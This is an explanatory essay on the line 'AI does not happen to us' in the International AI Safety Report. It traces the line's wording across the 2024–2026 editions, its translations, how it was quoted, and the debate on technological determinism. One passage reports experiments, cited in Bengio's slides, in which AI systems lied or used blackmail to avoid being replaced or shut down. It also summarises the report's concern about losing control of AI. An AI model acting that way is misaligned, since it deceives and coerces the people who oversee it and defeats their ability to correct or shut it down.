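# "AI does not happen to us": the line in the International AI Safety Report

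## Where does the line appear, and what does it say?

The International AI Safety Report reviews scientific research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how people can manage those risks. General-purpose AI means AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs the work. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025; "the 2025 Report"), came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris. The line appears near the front and again near the end: "AI does not happen to us: choices made by people determine its future."

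### The mandate and the experts

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-nine countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed there to support an international, independent report on the state of the science. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a short statement dated 2 November, sets out the terms. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair the report. Contributors were to summarise existing research without producing new material, and to make no policy or regulatory recommendations. Bengio explained in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, that the report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research.

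The ban on recommendations probably helps to explain the line's wording, since the experts may tell governments that they have a choice but not what to choose. In their Introduction, Bengio and colleagues describe the text as relevant to policy but "not in any way prescriptive". They leave policymakers to balance the opportunities of AI against its risks and to decide how much caution an ambiguous risk deserves.

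Ninety-six experts contributed to the report. Thirty-three sat on the Expert Advisory Panel, which commented on drafts. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one panel member. The other 63 were 28 writers, 32 senior advisers, Bengio, Sören Mindermann (the scientific lead) and Daniel Privitera (the lead writer). The senior advisers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

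Governments and international bodies nominated only the panel, about a third of the contributors. Bengio appointed the writers and senior advisers, as the report's procedures allowed. The line is therefore not a statement that thirty governments negotiated, as they would a summit declaration. Some of the launch publicity blurred this division. The UK government's press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, credited the work to 100 experts nominated by governments and international bodies. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), from Bengio's own institute, Mila, said much the same but gave the correct figure of 96.

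### What "AI" covers

The line uses only the word "AI", but in both places the next sentence returns to "general-purpose AI", which the 2025 Report defines. An AI model is general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, or if developers can adapt it to do so. An AI system is general-purpose if it is built on such a model. For instance, GPT-4 is a model, and the ChatGPT app is a system built on it. The tasks can all be within a single field, which is why the list of examples includes AlphaFold 3, a model for structural biology.

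The definition leaves out "narrow AI", which does one task or a few very similar ones. Bengio and colleagues draw on some evidence about narrow AI but do not cover its risks or autonomous weapons. General-purpose AI is also different from "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for a possible future AI that would match or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Several models already met the definition of general-purpose AI when the 2025 Report came out, so the line concerns technology that existed then as well as any more capable versions that follow.

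### The passage in the Key findings

The 2025 Report lists nine "Key findings" on pages 13 and 14. The first eight deal with capabilities, harms, methods of managing risk and open research questions. The ninth, on page 14, opens with the line.

Four short sentences follow the line. Bengio and colleagues begin by saying that many trajectories seem possible even in the near future, some very good and some very bad. One reason, given earlier in the list, is that further advances in capability could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". They then say that such uncertainty "can evoke fatalism" and make AI look like something that happens to people, but that the decisions of societies and governments about how to navigate it will determine which path the world takes. The last sentence gives the report's purpose, which is to help people discuss those decisions constructively and on the basis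 of evidence.

Philosophers usually use "fatalism" to mean that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*. In everyday use, it means resignation towards events that seem inevitable. Craig's *Fatalism* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes another version, in which human choice and action have no influence on future events. That version is the closest to the one in the Key findings, since the line contradicts it almost word for word. Craig finds the view "barely coherent" on its face and suspects that it only expresses resigned acceptance. The Key findings similarly treat fatalism as a mood that uncertainty brings on, not as a theory that anyone has defended.

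The Key findings describe people becoming fatalistic because they cannot tell what is coming, which is slightly odd, since people usually resign themselves to an outcome because they think it certain. Presumably a future nobody can predict feels like one nobody controls. That inference would be a mistake, but uncertainty does not show that we control the future either. Tomorrow's weather is uncertain too, and nobody decides it. Getting from "many outcomes are possible" to "our decisions determine the outcome" requires the further premise that human decisions are what separates the good paths from the bad ones. The Key findings assert this premise without arguing for it.

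Bengio and colleagues give the line a little support in the executive summary. They write that how fast general-purpose AI advances "is not a purely technical question", because it also depends on other factors, potentially including how governments regulate it. They say they do not discuss how different kinds of regulation would affect that speed.

### The milder wording of the executive summary

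The executive summary, which begins on page 15 directly after the Key findings, does not contain the line. Its conclusion, just before the Introduction on page 25, includes the key statement that "nothing about the future of general-purpose AI is inevitable". The same words had appeared in May 2024 in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the preliminary version that the contributors presented at a summit in Seoul.

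These claims are weaker than the line. An outcome can fail to be inevitable because of luck or an unforeseen technical obstacle, without anybody having chosen it. The heading over that conclusion is also cautious: "much will depend" on how societies and governments act. "Much" allows for other causes, while "determine", the verb in the line, allows for hardly any if taken literally.

### The passage in the Conclusion

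The Conclusion starts on page 214 and has five paragraphs. In the first sentence, Bengio and colleagues call the future of general-purpose AI "remarkably uncertain". They explain that the possible outcomes range from very positive to very negative, with "anything in between", but they don't assign probabilities. The possible benefits they list are in education, medicine, and research in chemistry, biology and physics, along with greater prosperity in general.

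The second paragraph turns to harm. General-purpose AI was already causing some in January 2025, through deepfakes, scams and biased outputs. Further risks might emerge, and the worst outcomes could include three:

- large-scale unemployment
- terrorism with the help of general-purpose AI
- humanity losing control over general-purpose AI systems

Experts disagree about how likely or how close these are. Some think they are decades away, while others think general-purpose AI could severely endanger public safety within a few years.

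The executive summary gives more detail on each. Many economists expected new jobs to offset the losses, partly or perhaps completely. A general-purpose AI system had sometimes done better than human experts with internet access at planning the production of biological weapons, and one company had raised its best model's biological risk rating from "low" to "medium". Building such weapons still took substantial further resources and expertise. Experts disagreed most about loss of control, which they define as a scenario where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Some thought this implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it worth attention because the harm would be so severe. They broadly agreed only that the AI of the time lacked the capabilities for it.

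That picture was already becoming dated when the 2025 Report was published, because the report considered evidence only up to 5 December 2024. Between then and publication, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than earlier models on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. In a note at the front of the report, Bengio wrote that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate", and that readers should keep the newer results in mind when reading the risk assessments.

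After a third paragraph on the limits of technical safeguards, the fourth opens with the line, now with a semicolon in place of the colon. The change of punctuation hardly affects the sense. What follows is different from the Key findings, however. There is no mention of fatalism, and in its place comes a list of the things that depend on choice:

- how general-purpose AI is developed, and by whom
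- which problems developers design it to solve
- whether people will be able to reap its full economic potential
- who benefits from it
- what types of risk people expose themselves to

These "and many other questions", Bengio and colleagues write, depend on the choices that societies and governments make now and later. The list breaks a grand claim into several smaller ones. Political decisions can plainly affect who benefits from a technology, for example through taxes or public spending. The claim is harder to establish for the types of risk people face. In the second paragraph of the same Conclusion, the experts write that the emergence of further risks depends on four things: how fast capabilities progress, which technical methods developers and regulators use, what governments and societies decide, and how well countries coordinate. The last three are plainly matters of human conduct.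 The rate of progress is only partly so, because it also depends on research breakthroughs, which the experts describe in the Key findings as hard to predict.

In both passages, the "people" in the line soon become "societies and governments". Neither passage names the companies that build general-purpose AI, although one can count them as part of society, and "by whom" in the list clearly alludes to them. In its press release, the UK government narrowed the group further by saying that the outcomes depend on the choices of "policymakers", while Mila kept to societies and governments.

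The fourth paragraph continues past the list to page 215, where Bengio and colleagues call it urgent that countries move towards "international agreement" and that more money and effort go into studying and reducing the risks. The report is not supposed to recommend policies, and this comes close to doing so, but it probably stays within the rule because it names no treaty, law or sum of money. Someone who reads only the Key findings learns that societies and governments have decisions to make. The Conclusion adds that the experts want those decisions soon and want countries to make some of them together.

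### Whose voice this is

No individual signed the line. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024) sets the ground rules for the report. It gives the chair "ultimate responsibility" for the report and the final decision on its content, "including wording in the final version". The named contributors share the credit. The Expert Advisory Panel meets at least twice to give feedback on drafts, and it sees a near-final version. Members who still disagree at that stage may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Neither of the two passages with the line has such a footnote. This is weak evidence that no government's nominee objected strongly, since a member may dislike a sentence but not think it worth a formal note.

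Governments and companies could comment on the report but not veto it. The panel included serving officials, including one each from the US Department of Commerce and the British science ministry, and industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. UK government officials state on the publication page, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that neither industry nor government had influence over the content, and that the chair and the writers considered all feedback and included it where needed. In the 2025 Report, the independent experts who wrote it claim "full discretion" over its content.

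According to a disclaimer at the front, the report does not represent the views of the chair, of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of any government that supported the work. Bengio can still be responsible for it as chair, because an editor can answer for the accuracy and balance of a collective work without agreeing with every sentence. The contributors themselves stress that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The disclaimer also calls the report a synthesis of existing research, which is a fair description of most of the report, with its well over a thousand numbered references. But the line has no reference in either place it appears, and it reads more like a moral the group drew from the research than a finding in it.

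Bengio, the report's chair, gave his own opinion in a 2024 post on the Interim Report. He listed among its main takeaways that the decisions of societies and policymakers will shape the trajectory of AI. He added that people should "take advantage of our collective agency" as soon as possible, because no one knows how long it will be until AI reaches human level.

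## How did the wording change between 2024 and 2026?

The view behind the line appeared first in the Interim Report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), in which 75 experts called the future of general-purpose AI "remarkably uncertain" and wrote that nothing about it was inevitable. The line itself followed eight months later, in the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. It does not appear in the executive summary, introduction or conclusion of the 2026 Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). That report came out on 3 February 2026, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026).

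The conclusions of the three editions compare as follows:

| | Interim Report (2024) | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future of general-purpose AI | "remarkably uncertain" | "remarkably uncertain" | "deeply uncertain" |
| Whether it is open | "Nothing about the future of AI is inevitable" | "AI does not happen to us" | "not fixed" |
| Whose choices matter | societies and governments | people, then societies and governments | developers, governments, institutions and communities |
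| What the choices do | settle many open questions | determine AI's future | shape AI's trajectory |
| What is urgent | consensus, and resources for dealing with the risks | international agreement, and resources for dealing with the risks | nothing |

### How the line replaced an older sentence

The 2025 Conclusion is an edited version of the 2024 one. In the 2024 Interim Report, the fifth paragraph of the conclusion opens with "Nothing about the future of AI is inevitable", followed by a list of things that depend on the choices of societies and governments. The 2025 report keeps the list almost word for word but replaces the sentence before it with "AI does not happen to us".

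The wording changed more at the front of the report. The Interim Report's executive summary begins with five highlights, and in the last one the experts write that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that the decisions of societies and governments "will determine the future of AI". The second half of the line is mostly a shorter version of that 2024 sentence, with "people" in place of "societies and governments". Neither the first half nor the remark that uncertainty can evoke fatalism has a counterpart in the 2024 executive summary or conclusion.

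The layout of the 2025 Report may explain some of this. Each of its nine Key findings opens with a short summary sentence, and the 2024 highlights do not. In his foreword, Bengio writes that the experts restructured the report to make it more relevant to policymakers. The line opens the ninth finding, so it had to be brief, and that may be why it is blunter than the text beneath it.

The claim became stronger without gaining stronger support. The Interim Report said that the pace of general-purpose AI depends on both the rate of technological advancements and "the regulatory environment". The 2025 report listed regulation only as a potential influence.

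The 2024 highlights also explain that experts often disagree about the most serious risks because they have "differing expectations about the steps society will take to limit them", about how well those steps will work, and about how fast capabilities will advance. For instance, someone who worries little about AI-enabled biological attacks may expect governments to prevent them, in which case the forecast already takes human choices into account. This is one of the better arguments for the line, but it is missing from the 2025 Key findings, where Bengio and colleagues write only that experts interpret the existing evidence differently.

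British officials were more cautious than the experts from the start. On 17 May 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the Interim Report with a short summary on its web page for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. In the summary, officials wrote that the decisions of societies and governments "will significantly impact" the future of AI, whereas the experts had used the stronger verb "determine".

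### Ciarán Seoighe's objection

The Interim Report has a page near the end headed "Differing views", where members of the Expert Advisory Panel could record their remaining objections. Both entries come from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, Ireland's member of the panel.

In the first entry, Seoighe objects that the general tone is "excessively negative". He grants that the experts call the future of AI open, but thinks readers could still conclude that humanity's prospects are "bleak no matter what steps are taken", which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He doesn't explain why, but presumably policymakers who believe that nothing will help have little reason to act.

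In the second entry, Seoighe asks for future editions to assess generative AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the spread of information, and to cover regulation alongside technical solutions. He also wants them to discuss human rights assessments, which organisations would carry out before they develop and deploy AI systems. He calls the lack of such a discussion "a significant omission".

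A fatalist believes, more or less, that the outlook stays bleak whatever anyone does. The next edition, published eight months after Seoighe's objection, mentioned fatalism by name and contradicted it. The writers may have added the line to answer him.

Some other edits also made the text more optimistic. The 2025 Report adds, near the front, that AI helps individuals and organisations "most of the time, in most applications". The 2024 and 2025 versions both say that the technical methods for reducing risks "all have limitations", but the 2025 one introduces this with a new sentence that ends "but progress is possible". Its Conclusion says general-purpose AI has "immense potential" in education, medicine and research, where the 2024 Conclusion listed these as promising prospects. Someone seems to have revised the text with its tone in mind. Seoighe was still on the panel, but the 2025 Report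 has no "Differing views" page, so he may have been satisfied with the result.

Seoighe's own account does not settle the matter. In an interview for Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), published the day after the 2025 Report, he said that Ireland had objected to earlier drafts and that the team in the UK had addressed the objections in later versions. But he was talking about fundamental human rights, the subject of his second entry. He did not mention his complaint about tone, and he seemed comfortable with a report about risks, whose focus he described as "what can go wrong?" The AI ethicist Susan Leavy, one of the Irish experts whose help he acknowledged, had joined the project by then and appears in the 2025 Report as a senior adviser.

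The order of events suggests that Seoighe's objection had something to do with the line, but it doesn't prove it, and there are other reasons for doubt. Seoighe said the report's language made the future look hopeless, while the 2025 Key findings attribute that impression to uncertainty. Bengio had already stressed human agency in his foreword to the Interim Report, where he wrote that the more we know, the better equipped we are "to shape our collective destiny". Many other people could also have influenced the wording, since the experts received extensive feedback from scientists, companies, civil society groups and policymakers after the Seoul summit.

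If the writers did mean to answer him, they did not do so thoroughly. The 2024 and 2025 introductions both open with a sentence announcing "a technological revolution that will fundamentally alter the way we live". In the 2025 Report, that sentence comes eleven pages after the line "AI does not happen to us", yet the revolution it describes sounds a lot like something that will happen to us. The 2026 introduction drops the sentence and starts with examples of what general-purpose AI can do.

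### From precaution to an "evidence dilemma"

A second change is in the paragraph that now contains the line. The Interim Report argued that general-purpose AI was likely to have a profound impact and that progress might continue to be rapid. From this and the precautionary principle, it concluded that there was an "urgent need to broker consensus" and to invest in studying and reducing the risks.

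The precautionary principle is, roughly, the rule that people should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting to prevent a threat of serious or irreversible harm. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which applies it to environmental damage. Critics argue that caution can also do harm, for example by delaying a useful medicine.

The Interim Report's conclusion invokes the precautionary principle, which is about how to act, so research on AI cannot show whether it is right. The principle therefore fitted awkwardly into the report. The introduction leaves policymakers to decide how cautious to be about ambiguous risks, but the experts made part of that decision for them by invoking the principle.

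The precautionary principle does not appear in the 2025 Conclusion. Bengio and colleagues still describe an urgent need, and they give the same two reasons for it, but the need is now "to work towards international agreement". "Agreement" is more definite than "consensus", which could just as well mean agreement among scientists. So the experts dropped a contested principle and, in the same sentence, asked for something more political. They also dropped a premise their argument needs. AI may have profound effects and may advance quickly, but this does not show that anyone should act urgently without some view about how to act on incomplete evidence, which the precautionary principle had supplied.

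The 2025 Report also describes an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk at all. The dilemma covers the risks of both acting early and waiting, while the precautionary principle is mainly about the risks of waiting.

By 2026 the dilemma had become central. Bengio and colleagues say their work aims to help policymakers navigate it, and they warn that early interventions could be "ineffective or even harmful". In the 2026 conclusion, they do not call anything urgent or ask for international agreement. Instead, they hope that policymakers in different jurisdictions will share a scientific foundation while acting on "their community's unique values and needs".

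### The 2026 wording

The experts published two shorter updates between the full editions. The first, on capabilities and risks, came out on 15 October 2025, and the second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025; *Second key update*, 2025).

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), the article that announced the first update, does not include the line. It says that a wide range of futures is possible, but that AI will continue to advance rapidly in many of them. It also suggests that individuals, policymakers and other institutions perhaps "need to brace for impact", a phrase people usually use about things that happen to them. However, the article ends on human agency, asking whether we will get better at evaluating, governing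 and adapting to AI systems.

Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of the 2026 Report. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the work on the 2025 edition, advised Bengio while he planned the new one. The change of writers shows in the conclusion, which has a new structure and shares hardly any sentences with the earlier two. The new team seems to have started afresh instead of editing the old text, so the line's absence is weak evidence that anybody rejected it. The 2026 introduction and conclusion are also entirely in the third person, whereas the contributors in 2025 wrote as "we" ("we continue to disagree"). A sentence about what does or does not happen to "us" would have stood out in the new text.

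The new wording is milder. In the introduction, Bengio and colleagues write that many aspects of how general-purpose AI will develop "remain deeply uncertain", but that decisions made today "will shape its trajectory". In the conclusion, they write that the trajectory "is not fixed" and that choices over the coming years will shape it. Neither passage mentions fatalism. "Shape" is also weaker than "determine", because we can shape something without fully controlling the outcome.

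The experts are also more explicit about what else shapes AI's impacts, listing "unpredictable technical breakthroughs, shifting economic conditions, and varied institutional responses". Of these, only institutional responses are clearly a matter of deliberate choice. The experts also distinguish between how capable AI becomes and what a given level of capability does to society, both of which the line covers with the phrase "its future". In early 2026, they thought progress in capabilities by 2030 could plateau, slow, stay steady or accelerate dramatically. The effects on society depend on how and where people deploy AI systems, how they use them and how others respond.

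The list of who chooses also changed. In the 2025 passages, "people" soon becomes "societies and governments". The 2026 introduction has "developers, governments, communities, and individuals", and the conclusion has "developers, governments, institutions, and communities". Both earlier conclusions mention developers, but only in connection with the technical methods that "developers and regulators employ" against risks. In 2026, developers are among those whose choices shape the course of AI, and they come first in both lists. The rest of the list probably matters less, since individuals appear only in the introduction and institutions only in the conclusion.

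## How has the line been quoted?

The line was in the current edition for only about a year, from January 2025 until the 2026 Report came out. It circulated mainly in summaries of the 2025 Report, most of them published within the first few weeks. Two of these summaries, one on a compliance news site and one from a law firm, quote it in full. The British government also published translations of the line, some of them odd. Others made a similar point about the report in their own words.

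### Two full quotations

Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key* was online by 5 February 2025, a week after the 2025 Report. Global Relay sells compliance software and runs a news site for compliance professionals. The article quotes the line twice, first as a pull quote and then as its closing sentence. Both quotations have a semicolon in the middle, so they came from the Report's Conclusion, not its Key findings. The headline loosely paraphrases the line and adds "judgment".

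The article credits the line to the report and quotes Bengio for a different sentence, about how fast the field moves. It includes both halves of the line and mentions that very negative outcomes are possible.

Global Relay's article is less accurate about present harms. Its writer lists deepfakes, scams and biased outputs as risks that AI can pose if researchers and policymakers fail to manage it, but Bengio and colleagues wrote that general-purpose AI was already causing these harms. The change makes the line more comforting than in the original, because it suggests that good choices could still prevent all of the damage. The article covers biological attacks and loss of control earlier, but not near the line.

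The other full quotation is in *International AI Safety Report published*, an article by the British law firm Wiggin. The article is undated, but it describes how the Paris summit ended, so Wiggin can't have published it before mid-February 2025. Wiggin took the line from the Key findings, where it has a colon, and put it at the start of the last item in a list of main findings. The rest of the ninth finding follows almost in full, including the very negative outcomes and the remark that uncertainty can evoke fatalism.

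Wiggin introduces this passage as "a more optimistic message". It is more optimistic than the earlier items in the list, which are about things like deepfakes, hacking and the limits of risk management. By itself, the passage is optimistic only if you expect people to choose well. Someone could agree with all of it and feel worse because they expect governments to choose badly. If the writers added the line to answer Ciarán Seoighe's complaint about the Interim Report's bleak tone, Wiggin's description suggests that at least one reader found it more hopeful.

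Wiggin then describes what governments did in Paris, where some people "appeared not to get the memo". JD Vance, the US Vice President, began his speech by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and the UK both refused to sign the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be safe, transparent and trustworthy, among other things. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, was disappointed by the refusal and by the lack of any sign of a promised AI bill. Wiggin doesn't connect any of this with the line, but these were government decisions about how to handle AI, which Bengio and colleagues had said would determine the path the world takes.

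### The official translations

On 18 February 2025, the UK government added Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish translations of the executive summary to its publication page. The translated files also include the Key findings, which contain the line. They may matter more than either quotation above, since many officials who don't read English would have seen the line only in translation.

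The French version is *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (Bengio, 2025) and the Chinese one is *国际人工智能安全报告* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). The table compares these two and the Spanish and Arabic versions with the English:

| Language | First half | Literal meaning | Literal meaning of the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | AI does not happen to us | | choices made by people determine its future |
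| French | Nous ne subissons pas l'IA | We do not undergo AI | the choices people make determine its future |
| Spanish | La IA no es algo independiente a nosotros | AI is not something independent of us | the decisions people make determine its (or their) future |
| Chinese | 人工智能并非偶然降临 | AI does not arrive by chance | the choices people make will determine its future |
| Arabic | الذكاء الاصطناعي لا يحدث لنا | AI does not happen to us | the choices people make determine their future |

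The French translation is probably the best of the four. "Subir" means to undergo or endure something, usually unpleasant, so it conveys the passivity that the experts wanted to deny. Like the English, the French repeats its verb two sentences later, where uncertainty makes AI look like something "que nous subissons".

The Spanish makes a weaker claim, because something can depend on people and still happen to them, as a traffic jam does to the drivers in it. The UK government's Spanish version also changes the sentence about fatalism, so that uncertainty makes AI feel "fuera de nuestro control", or outside our control. The Spanish description of loss of control, one of the risks in the report, uses nearly the same phrase. A Spanish reader could therefore take the ninth finding as reassurance that AI will not escape human control. The experts never agreed on that, and the English version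 of the finding does not mention control.

In Chinese, the first half of the line means that AI does not come about by accident, which is different from saying that it does not happen to us. When a company decides to automate a factory, the machines don't arrive by chance, but the automation still happens to the workers. The Chinese also omits "us", although the translators include it in the sentence about fatalism, where they describe AI as something that descends on us.

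The Arabic has the opposite problem. Its first half is word for word, but in the second half people's choices determine "مستقبلهم" ("their future"), which can only mean the people's own future. That is a common idea and has little to do with AI. The change is most likely a mistake, because the rest of the Arabic paragraph follows the English closely. The Spanish "su futuro" could mean either AI's future or people's, while the French "son avenir" can only mean AI's.

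### The same idea in other words

Several organisations described the 2025 Report without using the line. In its announcement of 29 January 2025, Mila wrote that the development of AI and its potential risks "are not a foregone conclusion". This is closer to the executive summary's claim that nothing is inevitable than to the line, although Mila added that outcomes depend on what societies and governments choose.

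The same announcement quotes Bengio as saying that the report aims to facilitate "constructive and evidence-based discussion around these risks". The ninth Key finding, which opens with the line, ends with nearly the same sentence, but there the discussion is about "these decisions". On the UK government's publication page, it is about "the uncertainty of general-purpose AI and its outcomes". Both texts omit the beginning of the paragraph and replace the decisions with something else. The change may be innocent, since "these decisions" makes no sense without the sentences before it. Mila mentions choices elsewhere in its announcement, but the government's page does not mention them.

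The Analysis & Policy Observatory, an online policy library in Australia, posted a catalogue entry for the *International AI Safety Report* on 7 February 2025. Its librarians took their summary from the heading in the report's executive summary that "much will depend" on how societies and governments act. The line is not among the seven key findings they listed, one of which comes from Bengio's late note about the o3 model.

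Computer Weekly's *First international AI safety report published*, which came out shortly before the Paris summit, paraphrases the line rather than quoting it. The reporter quoted the next sentence in the Conclusion, which lists what depends on the choices of societies and governments, such as who benefits from general-purpose AI. According to the article, this makes all of AI's potential future impacts "a primarily political question", which the choices of societies and governments today will determine.

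This goes further than Bengio and colleagues did, because they thought further risks would also depend on technical progress. They referred to choices "today and in the future", and the reporter's summary keeps only "today", which makes the present sound like the last chance to decide. (The full phrase is in the quotation directly below it.)

Although "political" is a blunter word than the experts used, the reporter noticed something the line leaves vague. "Choices made by people" sounds as if people choose together, but they disagree about who should benefit from AI and how much risk is acceptable. If choices do determine AI's future, somebody has to settle those disagreements, which is largely what politics is for.

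Computer Weekly also quotes Clara Chappaz, then the French minister delegate for AI and digital technologies, as saying that the report gives societies and governments the evidence they need "to shape AI's future direction responsibly". Her statement expresses much the same idea as the line, but uses "shape", the verb in the 2026 Report, instead of "determine".

### How Bengio sums up the report

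Bengio has tended to describe the report in terms of the risks it covers. *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*, a page on the quotation site CEOInterviews, transcribes part of a talk he gave for Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. He offers a "oneliner" for the report's main conclusion, that there is "no currently known method" to prevent AI's current and future risks, including misuse and loss of control. The page is a weak source because it doesn't date the talk or make clear which edition of the report he meant.

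Bengio's 2025 slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, have a similar emphasis. He first describes experiments in which AI systems lied or used blackmail to avoid being replaced or shut down. He then introduces the report as a synthesis of such trends and of many risks "threatening our economies, democracies and the future of humanity".

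None of this contradicts the line. People might have no reliable way to prevent a risk today and still be able to choose whether to look for one, or whether to keep building the systems that create the risk. But the two one-sentence summaries would leave a reader in quite different moods, because the line suggests that the outcome is ours to decide, while Bengio's version is that we don't yet know how to secure a good one.

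Bengio said something closer to the line in early 2026. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the 2026 Report, takes its headline from his remark that "the ball is in policymakers' hands". Like the line, the remark treats the outcome as a matter of human choice, but it gives that choice to policymakers alone rather than to "people". Speaking as a researcher and not as chair, he added that an international agreement is in the "rational interest" of various countries, and compared it to how countries have managed nuclear risks. The conclusion of the 2026 Report does not call for such an agreement, so it made sense for him to keep the two roles separate.

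### How far the line has travelled

Counting every similar remark would overstate the line's influence, because the idea was already in the press in July 2023, ten months before the Interim Report. Axios' *In the AI revolution, humans make all the key choices* (2023) argued that human choices "will determine whether AI improves all lives" or deepens inequality. It was also more specific than the line about who chooses, naming regulators, consumers and employees of technology companies, who decide which products to build and how.

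UN Secretary-General António Guterres later made a similar remark, in July 2026, when he launched the preliminary report of a separate UN scientific panel on AI. UN News (2026) quotes him as saying, "What we do with it is now up to all of us." He was not quoting the line, and his "it" means the science in the panel's report, not AI. He also warned that governments and the public will gradually lose influence over the result if AI keeps advancing before countries agree on common rules. If he is right, people can lose their power to choose by waiting too long to use it, a risk the line leaves out.

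Web searches for the line's exact words turn up a compliance news site, a law firm and the report's own translations, but no speech or academic paper that quotes it. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since such searches can miss much of what people say in parliaments or publish in journals. Still, given these results, it would be wrong to call the line famous.

Part of the reason may be that the line is not in the English executive summary, which busy readers are most likely to use. It is not in Mila's announcement or on the government's publication page either. A journalist who worked from those would have learned that the future of AI depends on choices, but would not have seen the line itself.

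## Is it true that people's choices determine AI's future?

That depends on how much the line claims. It could mean any of these:

- People make AI.
- Different decisions would lead to different outcomes.
- Societies can steer AI towards the outcome they want.

Nobody disputes that people make AI, but that doesn't mean they can control how it turns out. People also make recessions, through millions of decisions to spend less or lay off staff, and hardly anyone wants the result. The other two claims are worth debating: influence (different decisions lead to different outcomes) and steering (societies can get the outcome they want).

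The uncertainty that the Key findings stress does not show that people can influence or steer AI's future, just as not knowing tomorrow's weather does not mean we can change it. Steering is even harder to establish because it requires more than influence. A driver skidding on ice can change where the car stops by turning the wheel but may still be unable to keep it on the road.

The 2025 Report leaves out how regulation might affect the speed of AI development, so it offers little evidence on how much governments can influence it. The Report has much more on technical safeguards and testing, and that material is some evidence that developers can influence how risky a particular model is.

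### The determinist case

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a path that human decisions can do little to change. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, states this view bluntly in its essay *The future of AI is already written* (online by October 2025), which argues that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic pressures. Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of Mechanize and so a possible critic of the line, is listed in the writing group of both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, though contributors did not have to agree with every sentence.

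The argument is stronger than it may sound. Physics determines which designs work, so inventors who know the same science tend to find the same things at about the same time. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. Farming began independently in several parts of the world. Competition then spreads an invention, because firms and armies that refuse a useful technology fall behind those that adopt it. If AI is like this, our choices affect who builds the most advanced systems, and perhaps in which year, but not whether anybody builds them or how they eventually affect human work.

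A determinist can happily accept that people make AI, and that small decisions have small effects. The disagreement is about large outcomes.

One weakness of the argument is that it barely covers timing. Ten more years to develop safeguards for a dangerous technology could matter a great deal, even if the technology was always going to arrive, whereas it hardly matters now whether the telephone arrived in 1876 or 1886. The historical examples are also a biased sample, because it is easier to list inventions that several people made independently than ones that nobody made because nobody tried.

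Daron Acemoglu, a senior adviser to the 2025 Report, makes a different objection. He has argued for years that societies choose the direction of technology as well as its pace. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and the economist Simon Johnson argue that companies can use the same scientific knowledge to build machines that replace workers or tools that make workers more productive. Their choice depends on things like taxes, workers' bargaining power and what the people in charge of research find exciting. For instance, taxing wages more heavily than software gives companies a reason, unrelated to the technology itself, to replace staff.

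Nuclear power shows how much difference such choices can make. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. The two countries are neighbours with similar levels of wealth and access to the same science. This is good evidence that choices influence how a society uses a technology, but weaker evidence that they determine whether the technology comes into existence, because both countries made their decisions after others had invented the reactor. Germany could also give up its reactors without fearing that France would overtake it, and many people do not think that is true of AI.

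In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, at different scales. Historians who look closely at a machine find people making real choices about how to design and use it. Over longer periods and larger areas, in his account, economic and military competition eliminates the groups whose choices put them at a disadvantage, and those that remain look as though they had followed a fixed path. This seems to be the most useful version of determinism because it gives a mechanism. It also implies that people could regain some freedom to choose if they found a way to limit the competition.

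Critics also worry that determinism discourages people from trying to influence technology. Dotson (2015) writes that scholars widely recognise its antidemocratic slant, and is interested in how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable. Mechanize has a commercial reason to want people to believe this. But determinism could still be true even if believing it helps a company or harms democracy.

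### A race that neither developer wants

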